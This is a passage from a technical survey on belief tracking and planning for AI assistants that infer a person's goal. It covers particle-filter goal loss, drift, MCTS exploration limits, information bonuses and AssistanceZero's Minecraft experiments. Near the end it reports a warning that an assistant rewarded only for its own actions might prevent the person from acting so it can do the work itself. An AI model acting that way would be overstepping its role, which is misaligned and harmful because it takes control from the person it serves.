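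*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) notes that POMCPOW and related planners still lack a mechanism that would guarantee their performance with continuous observations. Lim and colleagues' guarantee for a whole sequence of decisions assumes that the assistant updates its real belief exactly between searches.

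## Belief samples that lose a possible goal

Most assistants with a very large number of possible goals cannot start each search with an exact belief, so they usually carry a sample of goals from one real step to the next. If that sample loses a goal, later searches never include it, however many simulations they run. The loss therefore lasts longer than the error from a node with a single particle, which disappears with its search tree.

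### How a particle filter updates a belief

A particle filter represents a belief by N particles. After each real action and observation it takes three steps:

1. It simulates the effect of the action on each particle. A goal that never changes stays as it is.
2. It weights each particle by the probability of the real observation in that state.
3. It draws N new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and gives them all equal weight.

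The third step, resampling, copies likely states and drops unlikely ones so that the filter doesn't waste computation on states the evidence has ruled out, but it also introduces chance. Suppose the two-goal assistant has seven A particles and three B particles, and the user answers "A". The weighted belief in A is 0.93, which matches Bayes' rule. But when the filter draws ten new particles from that belief, there is a 48% chance that none of them is a B. If it starts with 70 A's and 30 B's and draws a hundred, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

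Silver and Veness's POMCP algorithm achieves the same result without calculating weights. It draws a particle at random, simulates the action that the assistant took, and keeps the new state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. To save time, POMCP reuses the simulations from its last search, so the number of matches depends on what the search explored. If 300 of 1,000 simulations began with the question and the user answers "B", about 108 particles remain. If the user replies with a long sentence, there may be no match. Researchers call this shortage particle deprivation.

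### Why a fixed goal cannot return

A set of particles that lacks one goal is harder to notice than an empty set because it looks normal. Suppose the assistant's ten particles are all A's after the first answer, and the user then says "B" three times before the assistant acts. The exact belief in A falls to 0.07. In the filter, each "B" gives every particle the same weight of 0.15, so resampling produces ten A's again and the belief in A stays at 1. The assistant therefore expects a reward of 10 from acting for A, although the true expected reward is about −18.

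The error would fade if the hidden state kept changing. A robot that wrongly rules out its true position can recover when simulated movements carry some particles back there. Kantas, Doucet and colleagues explain in *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (2014) that in many changing systems the effect of the starting state shrinks exponentially, a property called exponential forgetting. The filter's error about recent states then stays bounded over time.

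The filter explores the possible values of a fixed quantity only when it draws the first sample. Each resampling can remove values but never add any, so eventually only one remains. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (Erol, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes this surviving value as "highly unlikely to be correct". The risk of error is greatest when there are many possible values, because the first sample may not have included the true one.

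### Drift without evidence

A particle filter can lose a goal even when no evidence counts against it. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, the filter has 50 particles for each, and the person does nothing informative. At every step, the filter draws 100 new particles at random from the current ones, with replacement. The number of A particles after the first draw has a standard deviation of 5. If it comes out at 54, each particle in the next draw has a 54% chance of being an A, so the share has no tendency to return to 50%. It keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 100%, where it stays because one goal has no particles left to draw from.

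Population geneticists know this process as the haploid Wright–Fisher model, in which every member of a generation copies its type from a random member of the one before. If one type starts with a share p, the average number of steps until only one type remains is approximately

$$-2N\big[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

When N particles are resampled without new evidence, one of two equally likely goals disappears after about 1.39N steps on average, or 139 steps with 100 particles. Antonovics, Veresoglou and Rillig (2019), in *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence*, checked the formula by simulating a population of 128. The formula predicts 177.5 generations, and their 10,000 runs averaged 175.0. The robot arm in the shared-control studies updated its plan 50 times a second. If it had used 100 particles and resampled at that rate, it would have become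 certain of one of two objects in about three seconds, on average, without any input from the user.

The average belief over many runs stays correct, because the expected share after each draw equals the share before it. Half the runs end up certain of A and half certain of B. Within a run, however, the uncertainty shrinks steadily. If b₀ is the starting belief in A and b_t the belief after t steps,

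$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_t(1-b_t)\big]=b_0(1-b_0)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{t}$$

With 100 particles, this measure of uncertainty halves every 69 steps. A designer who looked only at the average belief would miss the problem, but a calibration check would find it because the goals the assistant treats as certain would be the true ones only half the time.

Drift can also turn a harmless planning error into a harmful one. With an exact belief of 0.7, the QMDP assistant in the two-goal example waits forever and earns nothing. With 100 particles, its belief drifts to near certainty after roughly 120 steps on average, and it acts once 99 particles represent the same goal. In about three runs out of ten, it acts for B, the less likely goal. Its average reward before discounting is about −2.6, worse than if it had kept waiting.

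### Resampling schemes that avoid drift

POMCP's update is vulnerable to drift because it draws each particle independently. When the assistant waits and observes nothing, every simulation matches, and the update is exactly the Wright–Fisher process.

Systematic resampling prevents this. It lays the particles' weights end to end along a line, then selects particles at N evenly spaced points, shifted by a single random offset. If all the weights are equal, it selects every particle once, so the belief does not change. James Madison University's *CS 354 Autonomous Robotics* presents it as an easy, low-variance alternative to roulette-wheel drawing, which selects particles independently. If the particles for each goal lie next to each other on the line, a goal can disappear only if its probability is below 1/N.

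A filter can also avoid unnecessary resampling. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) decides when to resample by estimating the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of particles when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. An uninformative observation leaves it unchanged, so the filter doesn't resample and the belief doesn't drift. With 50 particles for each goal, one "A" answer reduces the effective size from 100 to 67, and further "A" answers bring it closer to 50, but never below it. A filter that resampled only below 50 would keep all its particles in this case, and its weights would follow Bayes' rule exactly.

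Lindsten (2025), in the lecture series *Sequential Monte Carlo methods*, lists both techniques as ways to mitigate degeneracy. Neither eliminates it, because early evidence can still remove a goal that later evidence would have made likely again. Suppose two goals, A and B, start out equally likely and the user answers "A" three times. The probability of B falls to 0.55%, and systematic resampling with 100 particles drops B 45% of the time. This rarely matters with two goals, since a user who wants B answers "A" three times in a row only about once in 300 cases. But if a thousand particles cover a thousand equally likely goals, each goal has about one particle, and a single mildly unfavourable observation can remove the true goal.

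### Adding new particles

Silver and Veness deal with deprivation through reinvigoration, which adds altered copies of existing particles. After each real step in their two largest problems, they add one new particle for every 16 simulations in the search. In Battleship, where the ships' hidden positions are fixed, an alteration might swap two ships of different sizes or move up to four ships. In their version of Pac-Man, an alteration moves one or two ghosts to random places, and they keep the new particle if it is consistent with the last observation.

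A new particle that matches the last observation may still contradict earlier ones. Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe reinvigoration as a heuristic that POMCP uses in place of a model of how likely each observation is. In one of their example runs, a reinvigorated filter had stray particles far from where the agent needed to be, although the researchers had deliberately included these particles to make the filter more robust.

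Repeatedly reinvigorating particles that represent a person's goal amounts to assuming that the person keeps changing their mind. Suppose the two-goal assistant replaces 5% of its particles at every step with goals drawn from the original 70/30 distribution. No goal can disappear from the particles for long. But if the user answers "A" and the assistant has to wait before it can act, its belief in A drifts back from 0.93 towards 0.7. After nine steps the belief falls below 0.85, where another question seems worthwhile, so the assistant asks something the user has already answered.

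The source of the new particles also matters. Giuliari, Castellini and colleagues (2021), in *POMP++*, studied robots that search a home for an object, whose location is a fixed hidden variable much like a person's goal. They identify two faults in the standard POMCP update with reinvigoration:

- It refills the belief from the previous belief, which favours old hypotheses over places the robot has only just discovered.
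- It keeps particles only from simulations that matched the robot's real action and observation, so it can lose a possible location merely because the search did not simulate it.

The new replacement rule removes a particle only if its simulation contradicted the real observation, and it adds new particles spread evenly over newly discovered places. In the hardest of three test homes, with a known floor plan and perfect object detection, the rule raised the success rate from 56% to 86%. The planner was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the belief update had caused many of the failures. Successful searches became longer, averaging about 34 robot positions instead of 20. Part of that increase could come from difficult searches that had previously failed and so were left out of the average.

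With a real object detector, success rose only from 37% to 45%. The robot rules out a location if the detector finds nothing there, so one missed detection can eliminate the true location. Keeping more particles would not correct this error, because it comes from trusting the detector too much. An AI would make a similar mistake with a person if it permanently discarded a possible goal after one ambiguous remark.

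### Jittering and rejuvenation moves

Statisticians face the same difficulty when a model of a changing system includes an unknown constant. *Uniform convergence over time of a nested particle filtering scheme* (2016) describes it as a hard problem that had been open for two decades. One common fix, jittering, adds a little random noise to the constant at every step, usually less over time, so that the filter can try values near the ones it still has.

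Jittering suits goals that vary continuously, such as how strongly a person prefers paperclips to staples. It can't turn "wants A" into "wants B" when there is nothing in between. It also adds uncertainty that the evidence doesn't justify, and *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) warns that the noise can build up and greatly overstate the uncertainty about the constant. Some versions compensate by pulling the particles towards their average, but if a person either loves or hates something, this moves particles towards indifference, which neither possibility supports. Kantas and colleagues report that jittering can work well in practice but needs a lot of tuning, and that the bias it introduces is hard to measure.

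A rejuvenation move avoids that bias by checking each change against the whole history. It proposes a new goal for a particle, then scores the old and new goals by how likely each was at the start and how well each explains everything the person has done. It always accepts a higher-scoring goal, and it accepts a lower-scoring one with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. In the earlier example, where the exact belief in A had fallen to 0.07 but every particle was an A, it would always accept a switch to B and would accept a switch back to A about 7% of the time. Repeated moves leave a correct belief unchanged on average, and they can bring back a lost goal.

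The drawback, Erol and colleagues note, is that each move takes longer as the history grows. They add that the inventors of one such method proposed moving particles less often to compensate. If the chance of moving each particle is one divided by the number of past steps, a filter with 100 particles averages one move every ten steps at step 1,000. A lost goal then takes longer to return later in the task.

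Rejuvenation can also fail when other parts of the state are hidden, because the filter then has only a sample of past events, and resampling also makes that sample less diverse. Kantas and colleagues tested this on a simple model for which they could calculate the correct belief. They used 5,000 particles with rejuvenation and ran the filter 100 times on the same 50,000 observations. After about 15,000 observations, its estimates began to vary sharply between runs. On average, its belief covered only a small part of the range that the correct belief covered, so the filter was overconfident despite rejuvenation. In another test, with 10,000 particles and up to 5,000 observations, the filter was consistently inaccurate about one parameter but did better on the other, and they could not explain the difference. More particles improved the results in a shorter test.

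This failure matters less for an assistant that can see the world and the person's actions, because it can compare goals against a history it knows exactly. It would matter more for an assistant that also had to infer changing hidden facts, such as what the person currently believes.

### Tracking the belief outside the search tree

Another repair is to separate the carried belief from the search, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer did in their experiments. Galesloot and colleagues do the same in planners for teams of agents, whose combined observations vary so much that simulations seldom match the real one. Their filter weights every particle by the probability of the real observation, so a goal can't disappear just because the search didn't simulate it.

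A separate filter requires extra computation and, like the weighted planners, a formula for the probability of each observation. It also has to resample at some point, so a fixed goal can still disappear. However, the weights provide a warning sign. Galesloot and colleagues multiply the total weights from successive updates to measure how well the particles explain the observations. In the example with ten A particles, the filter gives the three "B" answers a combined probability of 0.003, while the exact belief gives them 0.046. If this product is very low, the assistant could draw new goals and compare them with the full history. The cause could also be a wrong model of the person, in which case new goals might not help.

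### When an exact update is possible

If the list of goals is short, the assistant can store one probability for each goal and update them all with Bayes' rule, instead of representing its belief with samples. With a thousand goals, this takes a thousand multiplications per step, which is trivial if the observation probabilities are easy to calculate. No goal's probability can drift or drop to zero by chance, and a goal that has become very unlikely can recover if later evidence supports it. The search can still sample goals from this exact belief. Silver and Veness note that exact updates are possible in small state spaces, and use particles because their problems are so large.

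Other hidden variables make the calculation harder, but the assistant can still keep every goal by running a separate particle filter for each one. Each filter resamples only among particles with the same goal and estimates how probable the observations are if that goal is the true one. Kantas and colleagues explain that these estimates are correct on average for any number of particles. If the hidden state has the forgetting property, the relative variance of the estimates is at most proportional to the number of observations divided by the number of particles, so longer tasks require more particles.

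SMC², which Kantas and colleagues review, applies the same idea to parameters with too many possible values to list. It samples parameter values, gives each its own filter, and uses rejuvenation moves when too few useful values remain. Its computation grows over time, so it is unsuitable for an assistant that has to respond at a steady pace. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) adds that the inner filters can need too many particles to be practical when the hidden state has many dimensions.

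The number of possible goals grows quickly as preferences are added. Ten yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 possible goals, which an assistant can easily track exactly, but thirty give about a billion. If all of these are equally likely, a sample of a thousand has about a one in a million chance of containing the true goal, and the closest goal in the sample usually differs from the true goal on six or seven of the thirty preferences. Erol and colleagues point out that the number of particles needed for a close match grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A random sample of complete goals also could not work in the Minecraft-like building game, which has far too many possible houses to list.

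Sometimes the structure of the goals allows a compact exact belief. In the two-goal example, the assistant can calculate its belief from a single number, how many more "A" answers than "B" answers it has received. Storvik's filter, which Erol and colleagues extend, uses such summaries to draw new parameter values at every step, so no value is lost for good. Suppose a person rates options, and each rating is a weighted sum of thirty features plus Gaussian noise. If the starting belief about the weights is also Gaussian, 30 averages and 465 variances and covariances describe the belief exactly, however many ratings the person gives. Choices between options usually allow no such exact summary. For models without one, Erol and colleagues use polynomial approximations, which introduce their own error.

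An assistant can also track thirty independent preferences separately if each observation concerns only one of them. A complaint such as "that's not quite right" links them, because it suggests that at least one guess was wrong without showing which. The assistant then has to consider combinations of preferences, and sampling may be the only practical option. Rejuvenation moves that change one preference at a time help because they can correct one wrong guess and keep the others.

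## Questions whose benefit comes several steps later

An assistant with an exact belief and plenty of sampled goals can still fail to ask a question because its search runs out of time. The penalty for asking appears in the first simulation, but the benefit appears only once the search has found a different good action to follow each answer. If the assistant will use the answer many steps later, the search has to find a sequence of good actions. Until then, its estimate of the question's value depends mostly on the values it gives to positions it has not explored.

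### Two opposite errors from rollouts

Those values come from rollouts, and the simplest rollout policy that Silver and Veness describe picks actions at random. In the two-goal example, a rollout that picks randomly among the three actions that end the task averages −3.3 whatever the belief. The random choice doesn't depend on the user's answer, so asking first scores about −4.2. Acting for A needs no rollout and scores 1 from the start.

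A designer can easily make the opposite error by letting the rollout look up the goal sampled for each simulation. A rollout that acts on that goal always earns 10, so asking scores 8.5 and waiting scores 9.5, as they do under QMDP.

| What the rollout does | Act for A | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the task at random | 1 | −4.2 | −3.2 |
| Acts on the sampled goal | 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Acts on the user's answer, or for A if there is none | 1 | 4.2 | 0.95 |

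The same search can therefore initially favour either acting immediately or waiting. The third rollout ranks the actions correctly because it uses only what the assistant would know. However, its designer has to work out in advance how the assistant should use the answer. If the benefit is many steps away, the designer has to write most of the plan by hand.

Search corrects the overrating of an action better than the underrating of a question. It tries an overrated action often, and each try replaces part of the rollout with a better estimate, although in this example waiting stays attractive until the search is about ten steps deep. It tries an underrated question only a few times, so the estimate for that question stays poor.

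### How slowly the search corrects a bad start

POMCP's bonus for rarely tried actions comes from UCB1, a rule for a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines without losing too much on the others. An action tried n times in N visits to a node gets a bonus of c√(log N / n). The bonus for a neglected action keeps growing, so the search always returns to it eventually, but the logarithm makes the growth very slow.

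Suppose the benefit of a question is so distant that asking keeps returning −4.2, while acting returns 1. With only these two actions and c = 10, UCB1 tries the question about 19 times in the first thousand simulations and 51 times in the first million. With c = 1, it tries the question once and then not again for about 400 billion simulations.

Silver and Veness base their convergence proof on an earlier one for UCT, the version of the algorithm for problems where the state is visible. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the earlier proof is incomplete. That proof requires the losses from exploration to concentrate around their average exponentially fast, which is unlikely even in the simpler problem of choosing among slot machines. In a tree, the returns at each node also depend on choices further down that the search is still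 revising.

Shah and colleagues restore the guarantee with a bonus proportional to N^(1/4)/√n. With a multiplier of 10, this would give the question about 3,300 tries in a million simulations instead of 51. After M simulations, the expected error in the estimated value is at most

$$\delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(M^{-1/2}\right)$$

Here ε₀ is the error in the values at the edge of the tree, and δ is a factor below 1 that depends on the tree's depth but not on M. Running more simulations in a tree of fixed depth therefore does not remove an error from the rollouts.

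Their theorem covers only problems in which the outcome of every action is certain, as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes, so it doesn't cover questions to a user, whose answers are uncertain. Cömer and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes in 2025. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) prove similar convergence for a POMDP planner.

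Convergence can still take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014) shows this with a chain of D decisions, and *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) later corrected the proof. At each step the planner can stop or continue. Stopping at once earns 1 − 1/D, stopping later earns less and less, and only continuing to the end earns 1. Every attempt at the best plan that stops partway therefore makes continuing look worse.

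Orseau and Munos's inequalities imply that, with 16 steps, UCT needs more than 10^7,500 simulations to first reach the end, although a full tree of that depth has only 65,536 paths. Their numerical examples are larger than their formulas support. With a bonus of N^(1/4)/√n, the form Shah and colleagues use, a chain of 32 steps still needs at least 10^308 simulations. The rule used by the game-playing program AlphaZero has a bound that grows similarly.

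The chain is an artificial worst case in which nothing is hidden, and a planner could avoid the problem by never revisiting an ending it has already seen. But a long series of questions can have the same structure if each question leaves the assistant slightly worse off unless the assistant completes the series.

### The hallway experiment

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) tested delayed information in a simulated building. An agent starts in one of two identical hallways. Each leads to a room worth 100 and a room worth −100, with their positions swapped between the hallways. A sign in a short side passage shows which hallway the agent is in. Any action other than entering a room subtracts 1, and the agent moves and observes without error.

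In the smallest version, the agent must take at least eight actions between reading the sign and collecting the reward. A random rollout choosing among five actions takes one particular sequence of eight about once in 390,000 tries, though it may also reach the reward by a longer route.

Pokharel compared POMCP with a version that also favours actions that reduce the entropy of the belief, which is zero when one state is certain. The modified search chooses the action with the highest value of

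$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}} + e\,\frac{\Delta H}{\sqrt{\log N(ha)}}$$

ΔH is based on the largest reduction in entropy the search has found anywhere below the action, so an action can get credit for information that comes several steps later. The constant e sets the size of the new term. The search passes a reduction up the tree only once a node has a minimum number of particles, because a node with a single particle has zero entropy simply because it has too few samples.

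The table gives average total reward, with discounted reward in brackets.

| Version | POMCP | POMCP with entropy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hallway | 4.9 (2.0) | 82.4 (28.4) | 88 (44.8) |
| Short hallway, starting one step from the sign | −36.0 (−26.0) | 89.9 (55.2) | – |
| Longer hallway | 12.6 (5.5) | 52.7 (−0.1) | 86 (38.5) |

In the short hallway, POMCP never entered the side passage, while the entropy version almost always did. POMCP did badly even one step from the sign. Over 100 runs, the average score of an agent that guesses has a standard error of about 10, so the differences among POMCP's scores mean little. But the gaps between the two planners are far too large to be chance.

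In the longer hallway, the entropy version found the good room in 95% of runs, compared with 62% for POMCP, but its discounted reward was lower because it took so many unnecessary actions. If its other runs ended in the bad room, it took about 37 penalised actions on average, while the best plan takes 14. Pokharel suggests this may be because ΔH is not discounted, so a roundabout path to the sign earns as much credit as a direct one.

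The size of the entropy term is another likely cause. Pokharel set e to 500. Resolving a 50/50 uncertainty reduces entropy by 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which adds 132 to an action's score after a thousand tries and 93 after a million. In theory the term shrinks toward zero as the number of tries grows, but at any realistic search time it is about as large as the reward.

### Entropy and usefulness

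The hallway suits an entropy bonus because the only hidden fact is the one the agent needs. Laouar and colleagues tested another planner with an entropy term on three tasks where this is less true: tracking a moving target, collecting rocks with a noisy sensor, and a version of Laser Tag with about 1.5 million possible observations. On all three, it had the lowest reward of the methods they compared. A planner that ignored all future observations did better on the first two. They conclude that the entropy term may favour observations unrelated to the reward.

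That term measures how unpredictable the observations are, whereas Pokharel's term measures how uncertain the belief is, so the experiments do not test the same bonus. Unpredictable observations can be especially misleading, because random images from a camera have high entropy even if they contain no information about the person's goal.

Laouar and colleagues propose a planner that estimates the value of information directly. It has two versions of every action, one that uses the next observation and one that ignores it. The search lowers the score of the first version by a fraction κ, so it branches on observations only when they appear to increase expected reward enough. This allows deeper search, and the planner did best on all three tasks.

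This saving is risky for an assistant. If a task is worth 100 and κ is 5%, the search can ignore an answer that would add nearly 5. Laouar and colleagues also warn that the search may keep choosing to ignore observations if it has not yet found the benefit of valuable information, as with a question whose benefit is delayed. They prove that reducing κ as the search continues removes the bias in the limit, but that doesn't help if the assistant has to act sooner.

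### When a bonus leads to too many questions

Pokharel's bonus only guides the search, but other methods make information part of the reward. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya, Buffet and colleagues define a POMDP whose reward can depend on the belief, for tasks where reducing uncertainty is itself a goal. They prove that if this reward is a convex function of the belief, such as negative entropy, the optimal value is convex too, so existing solvers can handle these problems with limited changes.

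Certainty is useful to an assistant only as a means of helping the person. Suppose the two-goal assistant gets a bonus of 5 for every bit by which it expects a question to reduce its entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely goals. After a first answer of "A", its belief in A is 0.93, and acting for A is best for the person. Asking again would lower the person's expected reward by 0.49, but it would also reduce entropy by 0.11 bits on average. That earns a bonus of 0.55, which is more than the loss, so the assistant asks.

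With this bonus, the assistant acts for A only when "A" answers lead by two, and for B only when "B" answers lead by three. It asks 3.2 questions on average instead of 1.6, and the person's expected reward falls from 5.8 to 5.2. More computing time would not help, because the assistant already maximises its objective correctly and the objective itself is wrong.

Irrelevant questions can be even more attractive. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know which of four colours the user likes best, and the colour has no bearing on the task. A reliable answer provides 2 bits, for a bonus of 10, while the first question about the goal provides only 0.33 bits, for a bonus of 1.7. The assistant therefore asks about the colour first, and the user bears the penalty and the delay with no benefit.

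The designer can avoid this with a different bonus, adding w(H(b) − γH(b′)) at each step, where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the step, H is entropy, γ is the discount factor and w is a constant. Entropy is counted as zero once the task ends. The discounted bonuses then add up to w times the starting entropy whatever the assistant does, so the best policy does not change. But every simulation that runs to the end of the task also gets this total, so the bonus can guide the search only when simulations stop early.

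Information bonuses are also hard to compute inside a tree search. POMCP sends one particle through the tree at a time, and uncertainty can't be measured from a single particle. Fischer and Taş (2020), in *Information Particle Filter Tree*, use small sets of particles and maximise a weighted sum of the original reward and the expected information gain. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023), in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*, explain that the method is fast because it averages entropies over small samples, but that its estimates can be badly biased.

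In the two-goal example, a planner that samples only two goals estimates the question's gain at 0.16 bits on average, half the true value, because both samples are often the same goal, which leaves nothing to learn. The designer could compensate by raising the weight of the bonus, but the assistant would then ask too many questions whenever the sample was larger.

Zhitnikov and colleagues keep the full set of particles and save time by using upper and lower bounds on the information reward, which they tighten only as needed to choose an action. Their method returns the same action as the slower planner. It therefore avoids the error that comes from small samples, but it doesn't fix an objective that rewards irrelevant questions.

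### Finding the benefit without a bonus

Alternatively, the planner can shorten the delay by choosing whole sequences of actions, called macro-actions. If "ask, then follow the answer" is a single choice in the two-goal example, the first simulations give it an average of about 4.2. In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that online planners tend to perform poorly when they must look more than about 15 steps ahead. Their planner generates macro-actions with a fast route-finding method and handles robot tasks that require up to 3,000 steps.

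It also uses a reference policy, a starting guess about how to act, and penalises departures from it. The resulting policy weights each action's reference probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and η sets how strongly that value affects the choice. Suppose the reference policy asks and follows the answer only 1% of the time and otherwise acts for A. With η = 1, the assistant then asks about 20% of the time, even though asking is worth 3.2 more than acting for A. Route-finding can suggest useful movements to a robot, but a designer would need another way to find useful questions.

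Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs*, train a policy before the task begins. Their method, P3O, simulates many histories of actions and observations, each with its own set of particles to represent the belief. It copies histories with high expected reward, drops those with low, and adjusts the policy to make the actions in the surviving histories more likely. The policy therefore becomes more likely to ask a question when doing so leads to better actions later, without a separate reward for certainty.

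Experiments compared P3O with three other learning methods, two of which use the QMDP approximation. All four used the same particle filter with the true observation model, so any differences came from how they learned to act. P3O and the other method that avoids QMDP learned to gather information in a continuous version of the light-dark task and in a task where the agent has to manoeuvre to work out its distance from the target. The two QMDP methods struggled in both. Using QMDP was not a handicap in two standard control tasks where deliberate information gathering matters little.

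P3O can still overvalue questions, because it maximises an optimistic objective that gives extra weight to good outcomes:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta G}\right]$$

G is the total expected reward under the beliefs along a simulated history. Suppose a question in the two-goal example carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1, and there is no discounting. Asking once and following the answer then yields 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for acting immediately. With η = 1, however, the objective gives asking a score of 2.4, because the answer "A" leads to a high expected reward. Acting immediately still scores 1, so the assistant would ask when it should act. A smaller η reduces this error, but Abdulsamad and colleagues leave the choice of η as an open problem.

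## Learned planners and language-model assistants

A planner that cannot search far enough ahead to find the benefit of asking a question can learn to estimate that benefit from earlier episodes. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed for their house-building game, does this with a neural network. The same network predicts the goal directly from the history of the game, so the assistant never applies Bayes' rule. Overconfidence about the goal can therefore come from the network's training.

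### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which needs to know the result and reward of every move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so the network has to predict both. It is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory of earlier steps, and it has four outputs: a probability for each assistant action, an estimate of total future reward, a prediction of the goal, and a prediction of the person's next action. Each simulation in the tree search uses all four:

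1. At a history h already in the tree, the search takes the assistant action a with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction and adds both actions to the history, which gives a new history h′.
3. It estimates the reward for the step by averaging over the predicted goals:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

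4. When it reaches a history that is not in the tree, it uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of a rollout, then updates the averages along the path.

Here Q is an action's average return, π is the probability the network assigns to that action, N is the number of visits, and c sets the size of the bonus.

In the third step, the network predicts the goal again from the history h′, which includes the simulated human action. If the simulated player breaks the top block of a wall, the network can predict a lower wall for the rest of that simulation. The search can therefore count what the person's reaction would reveal toward an action's value, which QMDP cannot do. It also avoids the single-particle problem of POMCP, because even a history that the search has visited only once has a full distribution over goals.

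However, the predicted human actions and the predicted goals may not agree. In the two-goal example, the user answers "A" with probability 0.64, and that answer should raise the belief in A to 0.93. If the network kept the belief in A at 0.7 after either answer, the search would score asking at −0.05, and the assistant would act for A without asking. If the network jumped to certainty after either answer, the search would score asking at 8.5 instead of the correct 4.2. A designer could check for both errors in small problems by comparing the network's predictions after simulated answers with the results of Bayes' rule.

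The estimate of future reward has its own bias. The network learns it from rewards the assistant earned without knowing the goal, so the estimate does not depend on QMDP's assumption that the goal will soon be known. But if the assistant has not yet learned to use answers, its past rewards make questions look worthless. The bonus in the first step can worsen this problem. With c = 1 and 100 simulations, the values Laidlaw and colleagues used in training, an untried action with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of at most 0.01, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. AssistanceZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, which helps it try such actions.

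### The Minecraft experiments

The building game has a grid of 1,100 locations, ten block types (including air) and over 20,000 possible actions. Both players can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one usually loses 1. The assistant cannot ask questions, so it learns about the house only by watching the other player build and correct mistakes.

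Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with a simulated player that imitated recordings of five people, then tested each assistant with the same player on 1,000 houses outside the training set. They compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy from rewards without planning.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
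|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Removing the search at test time made no difference, but the network had learned its policy by imitating the results of searches during training, so search may still have been necessary. The test-time search was also small, with 20 simulations per action. Without test-time search, the assistant picks actions from the policy output alone and does not use its predicted goal. Checking whether the goal predictions are well calibrated would then be a poor test of whether the assistant acts too early.

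The result held with a more realistic simulated player that combined imitation with planning. AssistanceZero reduced that player's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. An assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning, which first learned to predict human actions and then imitated an expert helper, built 3%.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the remaining ones.

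### Errors in a learned belief

The goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently in training. An assistant with this fault may expect a new player to want one of those houses even if nothing the player has done suggests it. Laidlaw and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises the network for departing from the predictions it first made for each history. In a separate comparison, the assistant built 25% of the house with this term and 18% without it, although the margins of error overlap. These figures measure building, so they do not establish that the term made the predicted probabilities accurate.

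Memory mattered much more. Without it, the assistant's net contribution to the house was about zero.

The prediction also leaves out how blocks depend on one another, because the network gives a separate distribution over block types for each location in the grid. Suppose a player is equally likely to want a house with two tall towers or one with two short towers, and each tall tower needs ten extra blocks. The correct belief contains only these two houses. The separate distributions give each of the 20 extra blocks a probability of 50%, and together they describe about a million equally likely shapes, nearly all with gaps or unequal towers.

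This loses nothing when the assistant considers a single block, but it matters when the assistant considers what it could learn. Rewards in the game add up block by block, so the 50% is enough to calculate that placing one of these blocks has an expected reward of 0. Finding out whether one extra block is wanted also settles the other 19, so the information is worth 10 on average, because half the time the assistant goes on to place all 20 blocks. An assistant that applied Bayes' rule to the separate distributions would learn only about that one block and value the information at 0.5.

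AssistanceZero can avoid this error because it predicts the whole house again after every simulated human action. If the network has learned that towers usually match, its predicted probabilities for all 20 blocks rise when the player places one. But a planner that sampled complete houses from these predictions, as POMCP samples goals, would almost always draw a house that nobody wants. The separate distributions would also mislead an assistant whose reward depended on the whole house, because they put the chance that both towers should be tall at about one in a million instead of one half.

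PPO's failure was the opposite of overconfidence. Its reward signal was very noisy because it also depended on the simulated player's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose reward, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero built over a quarter of the house with the same evidence available, so PPO's inaction was not justified caution. Rewarding PPO only for the assistant's own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might then prevent the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

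### Comparing language models with Bayesian assistants

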